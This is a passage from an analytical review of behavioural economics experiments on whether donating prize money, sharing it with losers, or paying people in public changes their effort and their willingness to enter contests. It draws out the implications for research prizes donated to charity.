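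"Warm glow" here means anything that makes people work harder for an employer regardless of how much the employer gains, including a social norm of working hard when the work counts. So these experiments give better evidence against pure altruism than for any particular alternative.

In one group of Tonin's 2010 data-entry experiment, whatever a worker earned for the charity reduced the employer's own gift by the same amount. The worker could not change the total, which removed altruism as a motive. Contestants competing for the same charity cannot change its total either. Charness and colleagues report that productivity rose by about 15% between the two sessions in the donation groups and by 12% in the group without donations. If warm glow accounts for the difference, it added only about three percentage points in that experiment.

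In Southampton, the charity received the £10 donation even if the student barely worked, so warm glow from earning money for it does not explain why productivity still rose by a similar amount. Tonin and Vlassopoulos suggest that the donation gave a dull job a social purpose, which made it easier for students to identify with. Students may also have been grateful to a generous employer, but the people preparing envelopes hardly changed their pace when a charity unexpectedly doubled their flat pay for the last two rounds, or cut it from $7 to $3. People may react differently to a gift to charity than to a change in their own pay, though.

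The Southampton result gives reason to expect some effort even in a contest for a shared charity, where effort also earns the charity nothing. But that effort would come from enjoying the work rather than from a larger effective prize, because the losers would enjoy the work too.

### An experiment in which size did matter

Steward, Macis and colleagues got a different result with electric shocks in *Incentives and prosocial discomfort* (2026). They calibrated the shocks to the pain tolerance of 31 participants at Johns Hopkins University. Each participant then accepted or refused 210 offers of a shock in exchange for a donation of $0 to $20 to a charity of their choice. In most offers, the participant could also receive up to $10. The computer later picked one paid and one unpaid offer to carry out. Participants accepted more often when the donation was larger.

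Some of that increase comes from the offers with no donation, which in the unpaid choices gave nobody a reason to accept a shock. Participants may also have noticed the amounts more because they saw them all in quick succession, while each student in California and each worker pressing keys saw only one rate. Seeing more than one amount cannot be the full explanation, because some Southampton students worked for 5p a record on one day and 15p on another and did not respond to the difference. People may also find it easier to adjust a yes-or-no decision about a shock than the pace of their typing. With 31 participants and one kind of discomfort, the experiment is too small to overturn the earlier results, but it shows that people can respond to the size of a donation.

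Steward and colleagues' main finding was that the more participants received for themselves, the less an extra dollar for the charity affected their decision. Participants sometimes accepted offers with an added $2 of personal pay no more often than unpaid offers, and at the highest donations, they accepted more often in the unpaid phase than in the paid one. The formula for the effective prize, by contrast, simply adds the money a winner keeps to the value of the donation. If people respond to prizes as they did to these offers, a prize split between the winner and a charity would produce less effort than the formula predicts.

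The larger body of evidence suggests that, when the whole prize is donated, the term (a − b)d is small and doubling the donation from $10,000 to $20,000 would add little effort. But the experiments involve much smaller sums. Even the highest donation rate in Southampton came to only about £14 for an hour's work. People who work no harder for £14 than for £5 might still work harder for £10,000.

### Who responds to a donation

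Most of the 13% increase in Southampton came from students in the slower half during the first session, who became about 30% more productive when a charity benefited. The faster half did not respond to the charity incentive or to higher pay for themselves. Tonin and Vlassopoulos think these students were already working about as hard as they could.

Part of that 30% difference arose because slow students without new incentives were 20% less productive in the last session than in the first. The percentages also look larger because slow students started from a low base. With a donation, they completed about ten more records an hour, but the increase in correct records was smaller and not statistically significant. Their accuracy did not change.

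Among the same students, an extra 5p a record for themselves raised the number of records completed by 30%, and 5p a record for a charity raised it by 27%. The number of correct records rose by 31% with the extra pay and 23% with the donation. Neither difference between pay and donation was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that either incentive works better. People who had volunteered for a charity in the past year became 16–17% more productive when a donation was at stake, while the productivity of those who had not volunteered changed little.

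In the last session, the students who had been working for charities could split 10p a record between themselves and a charity, which received double what they gave up. About half (52%) gave something, and those who did gave 3.7p on average. Women were more likely to give than men (58% against 43%). The students who kept everything could have given the charity 2p by giving up 1p, so they must have valued a pound for the charity at less than 50p of their own. The value of 30 cents that the researchers in the earlier example place on a dollar given to charity is at least plausible for that half of the group.

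Students also worked harder when they chose the split than when the experimenters assigned 10p a record to the charity. There was weaker evidence that choosing the split made them work harder than keeping the 10p themselves. Tonin and Vlassopoulos attribute the extra effort to the freedom to choose. This fits an experiment by Fehrler and Kosfeld, described by Charness and colleagues, in which donations to a non-profit did not increase effort in general, but a third of workers were willing to work significantly harder when they could choose the mission. Both results suggest that letting contestants decide where the money goes will get more effort from those who care.

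### When donations put people off

A donation can also make people think less of whoever offers it. Cassar and Meier (2017), in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, worked with an Italian firm that hired about 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk to write three advertising slogans each. The firm then invited them to write three more. It told some workers about an extra payment, worth half their basic pay, that would go either to them or to a charity. The firm made this payment conditional on writing the extra slogans for some of these workers and unconditional for others.

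The share of workers who wrote more than three slogans was 5 percentage points lower when the donation was conditional than when it was unconditional. This happened even though only the conditional donation gave workers a reason to write more for the charity's sake. Cassar and Meier argue that workers saw the conditional donation as a way for the firm to get cheap slogans, and concluded that the firm was not a very kind employer. Workers did rate the firm as less socially responsible when the donation depended on the extra work.

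The overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The evidence is stronger for workers who cared little about charity and so had little reason to work for the donation itself. Among them, making the donation conditional reduced the share who wrote extra slogans by 11 percentage points, while making a cash bonus conditional raised it by 11 points. Cassar and Meier's model had predicted that these workers would react worst. The Southampton students, by contrast, responded equally well to both kinds of donation, perhaps because they were working for university researchers and had no reason to suspect a profit motive. A donated prize always depends on performance, so a company that offers one and profits from the entries might arouse the same suspicion.

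The choice of charity also matters. In a field experiment on Mechanical Turk, 944 gig workers could choose to take a job describing ten pictures with keywords. The job paid 50 cents in total, and the experimenters varied how much went to the worker and how much to either UNICEF or the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights group. Workers were about 30% less likely to accept when the money went to the NRA, though those who trusted the NRA were as willing as those who trusted UNICEF.

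When workers could keep the whole 50 cents, 79% accepted the job. Acceptance was no lower when 5 or 25 cents went to UNICEF, but it fell when 45 or all 50 did. The donation came out of these workers' earnings, whereas in Southampton it came on top of workers' pay. Those who accepted the job for UNICEF supplied no more keywords than those who kept everything. They scored much higher on an index that also counted accuracy and speed, but they may have been keener workers to begin with, since they had chosen to accept.

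Most experiments on charity pay recruit people first and tell them about the charity afterwards. To test whether a donation attracts people, Schwartz, Keenan and colleagues (2017), in *Opting-in to Prosocial Incentives*, put letters in the mailboxes of 1,000 apartments, inviting residents to bring their recycling to a collection point. The letters offered $2.50, $12.50 or $25 in cash, and some added that residents could donate the money to an environmental cause instead. Of the households offered only cash, 5.3% took part, compared with 1.6% (seven of 427) of those that could also donate. At $25, 13% of the cash-only households took part and none of those with the option to donate did.

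Schwartz and colleagues suggest that an option to give can put people off, even when they are free to ignore it, because people avoid situations in which they would feel they ought to give. In California, a charity had the opposite effect at 2 cents a record, raising the share of students who stayed from 40% to 73%. But those students were already at their desks when they heard about the charity, while the residents could throw the letter away. Researchers who read about a prize can ignore it just as easily, so donating the prize could deter some from entering even if it motivates those who do enter.

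Schwartz and colleagues found a similar pattern among 1,345 workers on Prolific, a British platform for online research. Fewer workers accepted a job when the pay went to charity, whether the pay was high or low. The drop was smaller when the donation was optional than when it was compulsory. At low pay, those who accepted worked harder for the charity than others did for themselves. They knew where the money would go when they accepted, so some of the extra effort may reflect the kind of people who choose to work for charity.

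## Do people compete as hard when others receive the prize?

The charity experiments described so far had no rivals, so nobody could lose. Adding a rival raises the separate questions of whether people choose to enter a contest and how hard they work once they are in it. A prize can attract more contestants without making any of them work harder, and the reverse is also possible.

### Effort when half the winnings go to charity

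Drouvelis and Rigdon (2022), in *Gender Differences in Competitiveness*, came close to testing a donated prize. They gave 250 students at the University of Birmingham word puzzles, each with four pairs of letters to rearrange into a word. Students solved as many as they could in three minutes. In the first round, they earned a piece rate, a fixed amount for each correct answer. In the second, each student competed against one other, and whoever had more correct answers earned twice the piece rate while the loser earned nothing. In the third, students chose between the two schemes. They were paid for only one round, picked at random.

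One group had a piece rate of 40p an answer, so a tournament winner earned 80p an answer. A second group had half those rates. A third group had the higher rates, but half of each student's earnings went to a charity the student chose.

| What the tournament winner earned per answer | Students | Average correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40p to keep | 64 | 9.8 |
| 80p to keep | 78 | 10.7 |
| 40p to keep and 40p for charity | 108 | 10.8 |

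Students competed about as hard for the split prize as for one they could keep in full, although the formula for the effective prize suggests they should have competed less hard. If a student values a pound for her own charity at 30p and a pound for her rival's at 10p, the split prize is worth 48p an answer to her before any warm glow, well below the 80p from a prize she keeps in full.

However, doubling the amount winners kept, from 40p to 80p, added only 0.9 answers, with a standard error of 1. Three minutes of word puzzles may leave little room for extra effort, whatever the reward. An experiment that cannot reliably detect the effect of doubling a student's own prize could also miss a real drop in effort when students donate half of it.

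Drouvelis and Rigdon merged the two groups without a donation because they did not differ significantly. Students with the donation solved 0.47 more puzzles than the merged group (standard error 0.75), so the effect could plausibly range from about 10% fewer puzzles solved to 19% more. The paper's regression table gives the effect as 0.37 (standard error 0.74), but the group averages show that the table swaps the donation and gender rows.

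The small average effect combines opposite responses from women and men.

| | Piece rate | Tournament | Chose the tournament in round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, no donation | 7.18 | 9.57 | 39% |
| Women, half donated | 8.82 | 12.18 | 39% |
| Men, no donation | 8.53 | 11.17 | 52% |
| Men, half donated | 7.29 | 9.22 | 49% |

*The first two columns give average correct answers.*

In the tournament, women solved 27% more puzzles when half the money went to charity, and men solved 17% fewer. The women's increase is statistically significant, and the men's decrease is borderline significant. Drouvelis and Rigdon had expected women to respond more strongly, and they suggest that employers aim such incentives at women.

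The evidence seems too weak to support that advice. The donation applied from the first round, so nobody knows how well these students solved word puzzles without it. If the donation group happened to include women who were good at the puzzles and men who were bad at them, the results of both rounds would look the same as they do now. It is also hard to see why a donation would make men work less, when halving the students' own prize had made so little difference. Earlier charity experiments also had mixed results on gender. Tonin and Vlassopoulos found in 2010 that women were more productive than men when working for a charity, but they found no such difference in their later experiment, and neither did Imas or Charness and colleagues.

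Competition seems to have raised scores about as much with the charity as without it. Scores rose by 2.5 answers between the piece-rate round and the tournament when students kept all their winnings, and by 2.7 when they gave half away. Some of that rise must come from practice, since the tournament always came second.

The experiment did not test what happens when the winner keeps nothing. Every winner kept 40p per correct answer, which may have been enough on its own to make people try. Each student also chose her own charity, so winning decided where the money went. That reason to win would disappear if both rivals had the same charity. The winnings also grew with every correct answer, so even a student who was sure of winning had a reason to continue, which she would not have with a fixed prize.

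### Effort when winners can share with the losers

Another way to let others benefit is to let the winners decide whether to share the prize. Cassar and Rigdon (2021), in *Option to cooperate increases women's competitiveness and closes the gender gap*, recruited 438 American adults on Mechanical Turk to compete in groups of four. Contestants had two minutes to solve as many puzzles as they could, each time finding the two numbers in a grid of 12 that added up to 10. The top two in each group won $6 each. In half of the experiment, each winner could then give any part of the $6 to one of the losers, and everyone knew this before starting.

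The rule slightly weakens the incentive for a contestant who would never share, because losing might now bring a gift. In a later laboratory version, people committed about 15% of their winnings to a loser. If the online contestants expected that much, losing was worth 90 cents, so winning the $6 prize left such a contestant only $5.10 better off than losing. Someone who enjoys giving would value winning more.

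Women solved an average of 2.63 puzzles in the ordinary contest and 3.41 when winners could share. Men's average barely changed, from 3.32 to 3.30. The overall average rose from 3.07 to 3.35, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between women's and men's responses is just significant (p = 0.046), and it weakens when the analysis controls for age, income and similar characteristics.

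People solved no more puzzles in the ordinary contest than they did for a piece rate. In extra sessions that paid $1.25 a puzzle, women solved an average of 2.68 and men 3.72. Women did noticeably better only when winners could share the prize.

That improvement did not reappear in the laboratory. In *Prosocial option increases women's entry into competition* (Cassar and Rigdon, 2021), 238 students at three North American universities solved the same kind of puzzle, first for $2 each and then in a compulsory tournament that paid $4 a puzzle to the top two in each group of four. Both women and men scored lower in the tournament when they had the option to share (4.46 against 4.93 for women, 5.13 against 5.82 for men). Scores in the $2 round were almost identical in the two conditions, so a difference in ability does not explain the lower tournament scores.

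Cassar and Rigdon count the laboratory result as a replication because the gap between men and women was no longer statistically significant. But the gap narrowed only because men's scores fell more than women's. The two experiments have opposite implications for a sponsor who wants more work, and neither is good evidence that an option to share raises effort.

People sometimes compete without a prize. *Experiments on Gender and Competition in the Field* (Chowdhury and Peter, 2026) describes a study by Delfgaauw and colleagues in which a Dutch retail chain ran sales competitions between its stores, some with prize money and some without. Competition raised sales growth only in stores where the manager and most of the staff were the same gender, and it did so in those stores whether or not there was prize money. This fits the idea that people value winning for its own sake.

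Professional athletes sometimes compete for charity with their reputations at stake, as in golf's Ryder Cup and the NBA All-Star Game. Learning whether the charity money affects their effort would require comparing how hard the same players try with and without it, because the payments alone don't measure effort.

### Who enters when others will benefit

In Birmingham, the donation had almost no effect on how many students chose to compete. In the third round, 44% picked the tournament over the piece rate when there was a donation, compared with 45% when there wasn't. With a sample of 250, though, the study could have missed a real change of 10 percentage points.

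The result is surprising for women, because the donation had made them more confident. About half of the women without a donation thought they had beaten their rival in the tournament, compared with two-thirds of those also working for a charity. Drouvelis and Rigdon argue that women stayed out because they were less willing than men to take financial risks. That could explain why women's entry was low in general. But women were just as cautious without the donation, so caution alone does not explain why more of them didn't enter when they were more confident.

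A simpler explanation is that half the money went to charity under both schemes, so a student who wanted to help could take the piece rate and be sure of a donation. The tournament offered a larger donation but risked none at all. A researcher deciding whether to compete for a donated prize faces a different choice, because her other work usually pays her rather than a charity.

In Cassar and Rigdon's laboratory experiment, the option to share winnings applied only to the tournament, and entry did rise, from 42% when winners had to keep their money to 58% when they could share it. Women's entry rose from 35% to 60%, while men's stayed at about 52%. Overall entry rose even though scores in the compulsory round had been lower with the sharing rule.

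Cassar and Rigdon's evolutionary explanation is that winning brings women status, as it does men, but can also alienate their allies, and that a gift to the loser helps to repair the relationship. Women may also value control over who gets the money. Neither explanation fits perfectly with an anonymous laboratory experiment, where the loser never learns who won, though people may bring habits from ordinary life into the laboratory.

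Sharing may also work as insurance. If winners might give something away, losers could still receive something, so cautious people have more reason to enter. Cassar and Rigdon found that tolerance for risk did not affect women's entry differently from men's. But this does not test the insurance explanation, which predicts that cautious people respond more to the sharing rule than others do.

Cassar and Rigdon were planning another version in which winners have to share. If women entered just as often, that would suggest they care about softening the result for the losers. If they entered less often, control over the money would be the likelier motive. The compulsory version is also closer to a donated prize, because the winner cannot keep everything.

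When students could choose, many winners kept everything. In the third round, 52% of the women who won and 42% of the men shared something, and the average gift was about a tenth of the prize. The option to share attracted women to a prize that they mostly kept. It would be a mistake to expect the same response to a prize that the winner has to give away. In the recycling experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, even an option to donate put residents off, although they were deciding whether to take part at all, while the students were already in the laboratory.

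### Prizes for the contestant's children

Cassar, Wordofa and Zhang ran an experiment in China in 2016 in which parents chose between competing and a safer payment scheme. According to Cassar and Rigdon's summary, mothers were substantially more willing to compete for a book voucher for their children than for money, and the gap between mothers and fathers closed.

Cassar and Zhang (2021), in *The Competitive Woman*, added experiments in Togo, Sierra Leone, Bosnia and Colombia. Among parents in Togo and Sierra Leone, men were again more willing than women to compete for cash, but the gap disappeared when the prize was for their children. In the paper's later version, the gap shrank by more than 10 percentage points in Togo, Sierra Leone and Bosnia. Vouchers for gender-neutral goods did not change the gap, so the effect does not come simply from replacing cash with something else.

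In Colombia, and among the Nana Benz, a group of women cloth traders in Togo, there was no gender gap even when the prize was cash. Chowdhury and Peter review many other studies in which the gap depends on the setting. Among the Khasi in India, where women head the household and control its resources, women chose to compete more often than men. In Sweden, two studies found a gap for mathematics but none for verbal tasks, which may be one reason the Birmingham word puzzles produced no significant gap.

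In Bosnia, the gap shrank even though the participants had no children and competed for things they would use themselves, such as beauty supplies and sporting goods. A wish to help others may therefore not fully explain the effect. Cassar and Zhang suggest that cash makes people think of competition as a male activity, and that the right kind of prize removes that association. If so, mothers may compete for a prize for their child partly because doing so fits what people expect of a mother, and not only because they want the child to have the books.

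A smaller gap between the sexes also doesn't necessarily mean more contestants, because the gap can shrink when fewer men enter. A sponsor needs to know how many people enter and how good they are, and can't learn either from the gap.

Even the experiments in which more parents entered provide little evidence about prizes for strangers, because a child is a special beneficiary. A parent who wins a voucher for school books no longer has to buy them, so some of the prize benefits her directly. She also has little reason to care about the children of rival contestants. In the formula for the effective prize, a is therefore close to 1 and b is close to 0, so the prize is worth nearly its face value to her. Few people value a charity that highly. The experiments show that people will enter a contest for someone they love, but they measured the choice to enter, not how hard parents worked afterwards.

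### Entering someone else

People are less keen to choose competition for someone else than for themselves. In *Do Nominations Close the Gender Gap in Competition?*, Ifcher and Zarghamee (2020) had 324 students at Columbia and Santa Clara universities add up two-digit numbers for five minutes at a time. Students could choose to earn 50 cents per correct answer or to compete, which paid $2 per correct answer if they beat 75% of the people in the room and nothing otherwise. Each student made this choice once for themselves and once for another student, who would do the sums and receive the money. The computer picked the other student at random, and the student choosing could see how that person had done in earlier rounds.

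Men entered themselves in the competition 63% of the time but entered others only 45% of the time. Women entered themselves 48% of the time and others 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students were about as likely to enter a man as a woman. Giving the decision-maker a tenth of the other student's earnings had no significant effect on the choice.

Ifcher and Zarghamee conclude that men enter themselves more often partly because they enjoy the thrill of competing, which they don't get when somebody else competes. Caution on another person's behalf could produce the same pattern. About 16% of students gave such caution as a reason, and those students were 41 percentage points less likely to choose the tournament.

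This differs from a donated prize because here the person who receives the money also does the work. A contestant who competes for a charity still gets the thrill of competing. If much of men's willingness to enter comes from enjoying competition, donating the prize should deter them less than the lost earnings alone would suggest.

When someone else chose for them, students entered in the tournament did not improve on their earlier scores significantly more or less than students put on the piece rate. Ifcher and Zarghamee do not compare these tournament students with students who entered themselves, so the experiment does not show whether contestants would try less hard if a sponsor relied on nominations. Chowdhury and Peter mention a second laboratory study, by Fornwagner and colleagues, in which the gender gap in entry also disappeared when another person decided who entered.

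Parents treat boys and girls less evenly than these students treated strangers. Chowdhury and Peter describe research by Tungodden and Willén, who found that Norwegian parents chose more competitive settings for their sons than for their daughters, because of what they thought their children would like. Parents in China did the same, but the difference shrank when they learned their children's past mathematics scores. Good information about the contestant seems to matter at least as much as who decides.

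### When the winner keeps the prize and others benefit from the work

Unlike with a donated prize, the winner of many research prizes keeps the money, and everyone else benefits from the work, including the work of those who lose. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2022), in *Competition among public good providers for donor rewards*, studied this arrangement with 480 participants in Innsbruck. "Effort" meant money that participants gave up, not work.

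Participants formed groups of eight, with four providers and four donors. In each round, every provider had 100 tokens and could put any number of them into a common fund. Each token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each of the eight people, so the provider lost 0.6 tokens by contributing it, while the group received 3.2 in total. Donors could not contribute to the fund, but after five rounds they could start offering the providers rewards from their own tokens. Providers saw the total on offer before deciding how much to contribute.

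Some groups divided the rewards in proportion to contributions, and some gave everything to the top contributor. Others excluded only the lowest contributor and divided the rewards proportionally among the other three.

The models from the first section predict how much self-interested providers would contribute if donors offered T tokens in total and each contributed token cost the provider 0.6 tokens. With proportional shares, the lottery formula applies, and each provider contributes 3T/(16 × 0.6). When the top contributor takes everything, the contest is an all-pay auction, in which the contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth, so each contributes T/(4 × 0.6) on average. For a pot of 70 tokens, about what donors offered in the winner-takes-all groups, the predicted contribution is 22 tokens each with proportional shares and an average of 29 with a single winner.

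| How groups divided the rewards | Rise in the first round with rewards | Average rise over ten rounds | Decisions to contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to contributions | 11 | 17 | 25% |
| Everything to the top contributor | 26 | 21 | 30% |
| Nothing to the lowest contributor | 19 | 23 | 21% |
| No rewards | – | – | 50% |

*Rises are in tokens per provider, relative to groups without rewards and adjusted for what each group contributed in the first five rounds.*

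All three rules raised contributions. Giving everything to the winner clearly did better than proportional shares at first, but over ten rounds the differences between the rules were not statistically significant. With only 12 to 21 groups under each rule, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for one of them. Donors were about equally generous under all three.

The initial advantage may have faded because of how people reacted to winning and losing. Under winner-takes-all, providers who had just won contributed less in the next round, perhaps hoping to win again with a smaller contribution. Those who had lost contributed more, but usually not enough to catch up, and the same people tended to keep winning. A research prize offered only once resembles the first round more than the tenth, which favors a single winner. If the prize is offered every year to mostly the same contestants,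 sharing the money would probably reduce their effort only slightly.

The division of the money did matter in earlier experiments that Struwe and colleagues summarise. Donors' rewards raised contributions when providers' shares were proportional to what they contributed, but not when all providers received equal shares. Providers had no reputation to protect, because nobody in the contests learned what any individual had given or who had won.

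## What does an audience add to effort for a cause?

Unlike the anonymous providers in Innsbruck, a researcher who competes for a donated prize usually has colleagues watching. So far we have treated r, the part of the effective prize that comes from reputation, as fixed even when the sponsor adds cash. That may be wrong, because colleagues who see her get paid for working for a good cause can't tell whether she did it for the cause or the money.

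### How pay changes what a good deed reveals

Bénabou and Tirole (2005), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, turned this suspicion into a model, which they published as an article the following year. A person decides how much effort, e, to put into a good cause, and picks the amount that maximises

(v + uy)e − c(e) + λE(v | e, y) − μE(u | e, y).

Here v is what each unit of effort for the cause is worth to her, including warm glow, and y is her pay per unit. She values a dollar at u, so the pay adds uy per unit. The burden of the effort is c(e). The last two terms are her image motivation, the wish to look generous and not greedy. People differ in v and u, and observers can't see either, so they estimate both from her effort and her pay. E(v | e, y) is their estimate of her generosity, and E(u | e, y) is their estimate of her greed. The weights λ and μ measure how much she cares about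 each estimate, and both grow with the number of people who will hear what she did.

If there is no pay and everyone cares equally about their image, people differ in effort only because they differ in v, so observers can work out exactly how generous each person is. Anyone who wants to look more generous has to work harder, which raises everybody's effort. When there is pay, observers can infer only the sum v + uy from effort. A hard worker may care about the cause or about the money, and observers have to estimate how much each contributes.

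How they divide it depends on the pay. Suppose the effort costs e²/2, and v and u follow independent normal distributions. Another unit of effort then raises the estimate of her generosity by

ρ = 1/(1 + θ²y²)

and the estimate of her greed by

χ = θ²y/(1 + θ²y²),

where θ is the standard deviation of u divided by that of v. She works until the cost of another unit equals everything she gains from it, which gives

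e = v + uy + λρ − μχ.

Without pay, ρ is 1 and χ is 0, so she gets full credit for generosity and no blame for greed. As y rises, uy raises her effort, but ρ falls, which weakens her reason to impress people. Total effort drops if the second effect is larger. The table gives an example in which v averages 2, u averages 1, θ is 1, and people want to look generous (λ = 4) but don't mind looking greedy (μ = 0).

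| Pay per unit | Credit for generosity (ρ) | Average effort, nobody watching | Average effort, with an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 6 | 6.2 |

More pay always produces more effort when nobody is watching, but with an audience, any pay between about 0.3 and 3.7 reduces average effort below its unpaid level. A sponsor would therefore do better to offer nothing unless it could offer a lot. This result depends on people strongly wanting to look generous. If λ, the strength of that desire, were below about 1.5 in this example, effort would always rise with pay, though more slowly than in private.

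A dislike of looking greedy makes small payments more harmful to effort. With μ = 2, average effort at a pay of 1 would be 4 instead of 5, and even the smallest payment would reduce effort, because people can look greedy once they work for a profit. Bénabou and Tirole note that this happens only when the pay exceeds the value of the person's time, which can be well above zero outside the laboratory. For example, a researcher who spends a month to win $500 would hardly look greedy for keeping it.

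Pay also changes who contributes. It attracts people who like money, and it can drive away some who used to contribute because doing so showed they were generous. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1973 study by William Upton in which an offer of money for blood led regular donors to give less and people who had never given to give more.

Publicity has a similar drawback when some people care much more about their image than others. Observers then suspect that a very public good deed was done for show, and give less credit for it. In the model, once publicity is high, the extra effort it produces grows only with the cube root of publicity, so a sponsor would have to make contributions eight times as visible to double that effort.

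### Pressing keys in front of other students

An experiment at Princeton tested the model with 161 undergraduates, who earned money for a charity by pressing two keys in turn for up to five minutes. Each of the first 200 pairs of presses earned the charity 1 cent, each of the next 200 half a cent, and so on down to a hundredth of a cent. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to work for the American Red Cross or the National Rifle Association, with or without earning the same amount for herself, and in private or in public. Students in the public groups had to tell the others in the room afterwards which charity they had worked for, how much they had earned for it and how much they had made themselves.

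Most of the analysis groups the charities by how each student thought other Princeton students felt about them. These were the averages for charities that students believed others liked.

| | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| No pay for the student | 548 | 822 |
| Same amount for the student | 740 | 702 |

*Pairs of key presses.*

Without pay, an audience raised students' effort by half. The additional 274 pairs were worth less than 70 cents to the charity, so the extra money is unlikely to have motivated them. With pay, students worked about as hard whether or not anyone would hear about it. Pay raised effort by about a third in private but not in public, a statistically significant difference.

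The drop from 822 to 702 could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that pay reduces effort in public. In a regression covering both charities, the estimated effect of pay in public is 89 fewer pairs, with a plausible range from about 270 fewer to 95 more. The experiment supports the weaker claim that pay raised effort in private but failed to raise it in public. In the model, this means the loss of image motivation roughly offset the gain from the money. Each of the eight groups had only about 20 students, so the size of every effect is uncertain.

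Students might also have worked harder in public to show how fast they could press keys, or because they felt watched. Both explanations are unlikely, because an audience made no significant difference when students worked without pay for a charity they thought others disliked. Those students completed only 200 to 300 pairs. The students in the public groups had not reached their physical limit. The experimenters offered 26 other students up to $20 for speed, and these students averaged 1,290 pairs, compared with 857 for those working for the Red Cross in public.

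Some of the results for the disliked charity fit the model less well. Under the model, an audience should have discouraged students from helping a cause that others disliked, but it didn't, perhaps because they felt obliged to press the keys a few hundred times. Pay should also have been especially welcome in public, because a student could say she did it for the money. But pay raised effort from 204 to 559 pairs in private and had no effect in public. A fear of looking greedy could explain this, but a loss of credit for generosity could not, since helping a disliked charity earned no credit. The evidence is thin, because the difference between public and private is borderline significant when the analysis uses students' own impressions of the charities (p = 0.06) and could easily be due to chance for the NRA on its own (p = 0.32).

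The same experimenters ran a rougher version at a gym at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where people cycled for up to ten minutes and earned $1 a mile for a charity. Some rode on the main exercise floor and others in a private room. Paying the cyclists themselves added 0.56 miles in private and nothing in public, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Without pay, an audience added about 0.28 miles, but that could be due to chance. The experimenters offered pay only in the last weeks of the campaign, so the people who came then may have differed from those who came earlier. All four charities took sides in the American disputes over guns and abortion, so none had the Red Cross's broad appeal.

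### How far to trust the result

Dan Ariely was one of the three experimenters, and the forum post *On Hreha on Behavioral Economics* mentions that fraud was later found in a different experiment of his. This makes an independent replication more valuable, and none is easy to find, though it is not evidence against the Princeton data.

The general idea that rewards can reduce what people do for a cause has better support. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which schoolchildren collecting for charity brought in less money when they were paid by results. A later field experiment, *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), also found that people collected less with low pay than with no incentive, and more with non-monetary incentives than with either. In 2024, Holzmeister and colleagues replicated a related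 result from Chao's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (2017).

This evidence doesn't establish that image is the cause, because pay might also make helping less satisfying in itself, even without an audience. Lancker (2025) favours that explanation for a donation game in which crowding out was strongest among the more generous donors. In the Princeton experiment, pay raised effort when nobody was watching, so any loss of satisfaction must have been smaller than the attraction of the money. Comparing public and private effort is the experiment's main contribution, because an experiment that varied only the pay couldn't separate the two explanations.

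### People whose generosity is already known

If pay crowds out the motive to look good, it should reduce effort less among people with little image to gain. Someone whose colleagues already know how generous she is can't change their opinion much with one more good deed. She has less reason to work hard to impress them, and less reason to worry that a payment will make her look greedy.

In a laboratory experiment, Exley (2013), *Incentives for Prosocial Behavior*, compared people whose reputations as volunteers were public with people whose reputations were private. Public pay was much less likely to crowd out effort among those with public reputations, particularly women. In the version published in 2018, people with a history of volunteering responded less to image concerns if others knew about that history. They were less likely to volunteer, but public pay was also less likely to discourage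 them.

A well-known benefactor might accept a sponsor's cash prize without embarrassment, but the promise of public credit would do little to make her compete. Newcomers would value the credit more and be more easily put off by cash. This applies only to a reputation for generosity. A researcher can be well known for her kindness while her colleagues are still making up their minds about her work.

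Records of real work over a full year support the same conclusion. In *Why Volunteer?*, Carpenter and Myers studied volunteer firefighters in Vermont, who carry pagers and decide call by call whether to turn out. Six fire departments supplied their records for 2005, which the researchers matched to survey responses from 122 firefighters. The records were useful because 91% of firefighters overestimated their hours.

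Carpenter and Myers measured concern for image by asking whether people had paid extra for a special licence plate. Most firefighters who had one chose a plate with a Maltese cross, which identifies them to other drivers as members of the fire service. The researchers measured altruism by letting each person divide $100 between themselves and a charity, with a one-in-ten chance that the division would be carried out.

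Altruism and concern for image were associated with different kinds of work. People who gave more to charity were somewhat more likely to be firefighters. Among firefighters, those who gave more reported more hours of training, which few outsiders see, but were no more likely to answer a call. Firefighters with special license plates reported no more training than others, but they were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to turn out for a call, in uniform and on a red truck, where the public can see them.

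Some of the departments paid small hourly stipends. Firefighters without special plates were about 16 percentage points more likely to answer a call if their department paid. Those with special plates were an estimated 4 points less likely to answer if it paid, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In departments without stipends, firefighters with plates were 28 points more likely to turn out than those without, compared with only 8 points in departments that paid. This is what the model predicts if pay makes turning out less impressive.

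The plate is a crude measure, however, because keen firefighters may buy one out of pride in the work they already do. The stipends also vary only between six departments, which may differ in other ways, and the difference between firefighters with and without plates is significant only at the 10% level. This would be weak evidence on its own, but it is more persuasive alongside the Princeton result because the two studies have different weaknesses. The Princeton study used random assignment but lasted only five minutes, while the firefighter study had no random assignment but covered a year of tiring and sometimes dangerous work.

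The firefighters, like the students at Princeton, responded to pay only when image was of little concern. Neither study found a clear fall in total effort, so the fall shown in the middle rows of the table above remains a theoretical possibility for work in front of an audience.

### What carries over to a contest

Participants in these studies worked for a cause in front of an audience, without competing against anyone. They could gain a reputation for generosity from that audience. A contest for a donated prize also offers this, but entrants may earn much of that reputation just by entering.

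At Princeton, the audience learned how much each student had raised, which depended almost entirely on effort, whereas the audience of a research prize usually learns only who won. Winning is poor evidence of devotion to the cause, because a gifted or lucky researcher may win with little work while a more devoted one loses. Entering is better evidence, since everyone who enters has agreed to work for a prize they can't keep. But credit for entering, like warm glow from entering, attracts contestants without making them work harder.

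The credit an entrant gets should also depend on how many others enter. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, when only a few unusually generous people do something, the main attraction is honour, which shrinks as less generous people join in. When almost everybody does it, they do it mainly to avoid the shame of being an exception. Most researchers never enter any given prize contest, and nobody thinks less of them for it, so public credit for generosity should attract the first few entrants more strongly than later ones.

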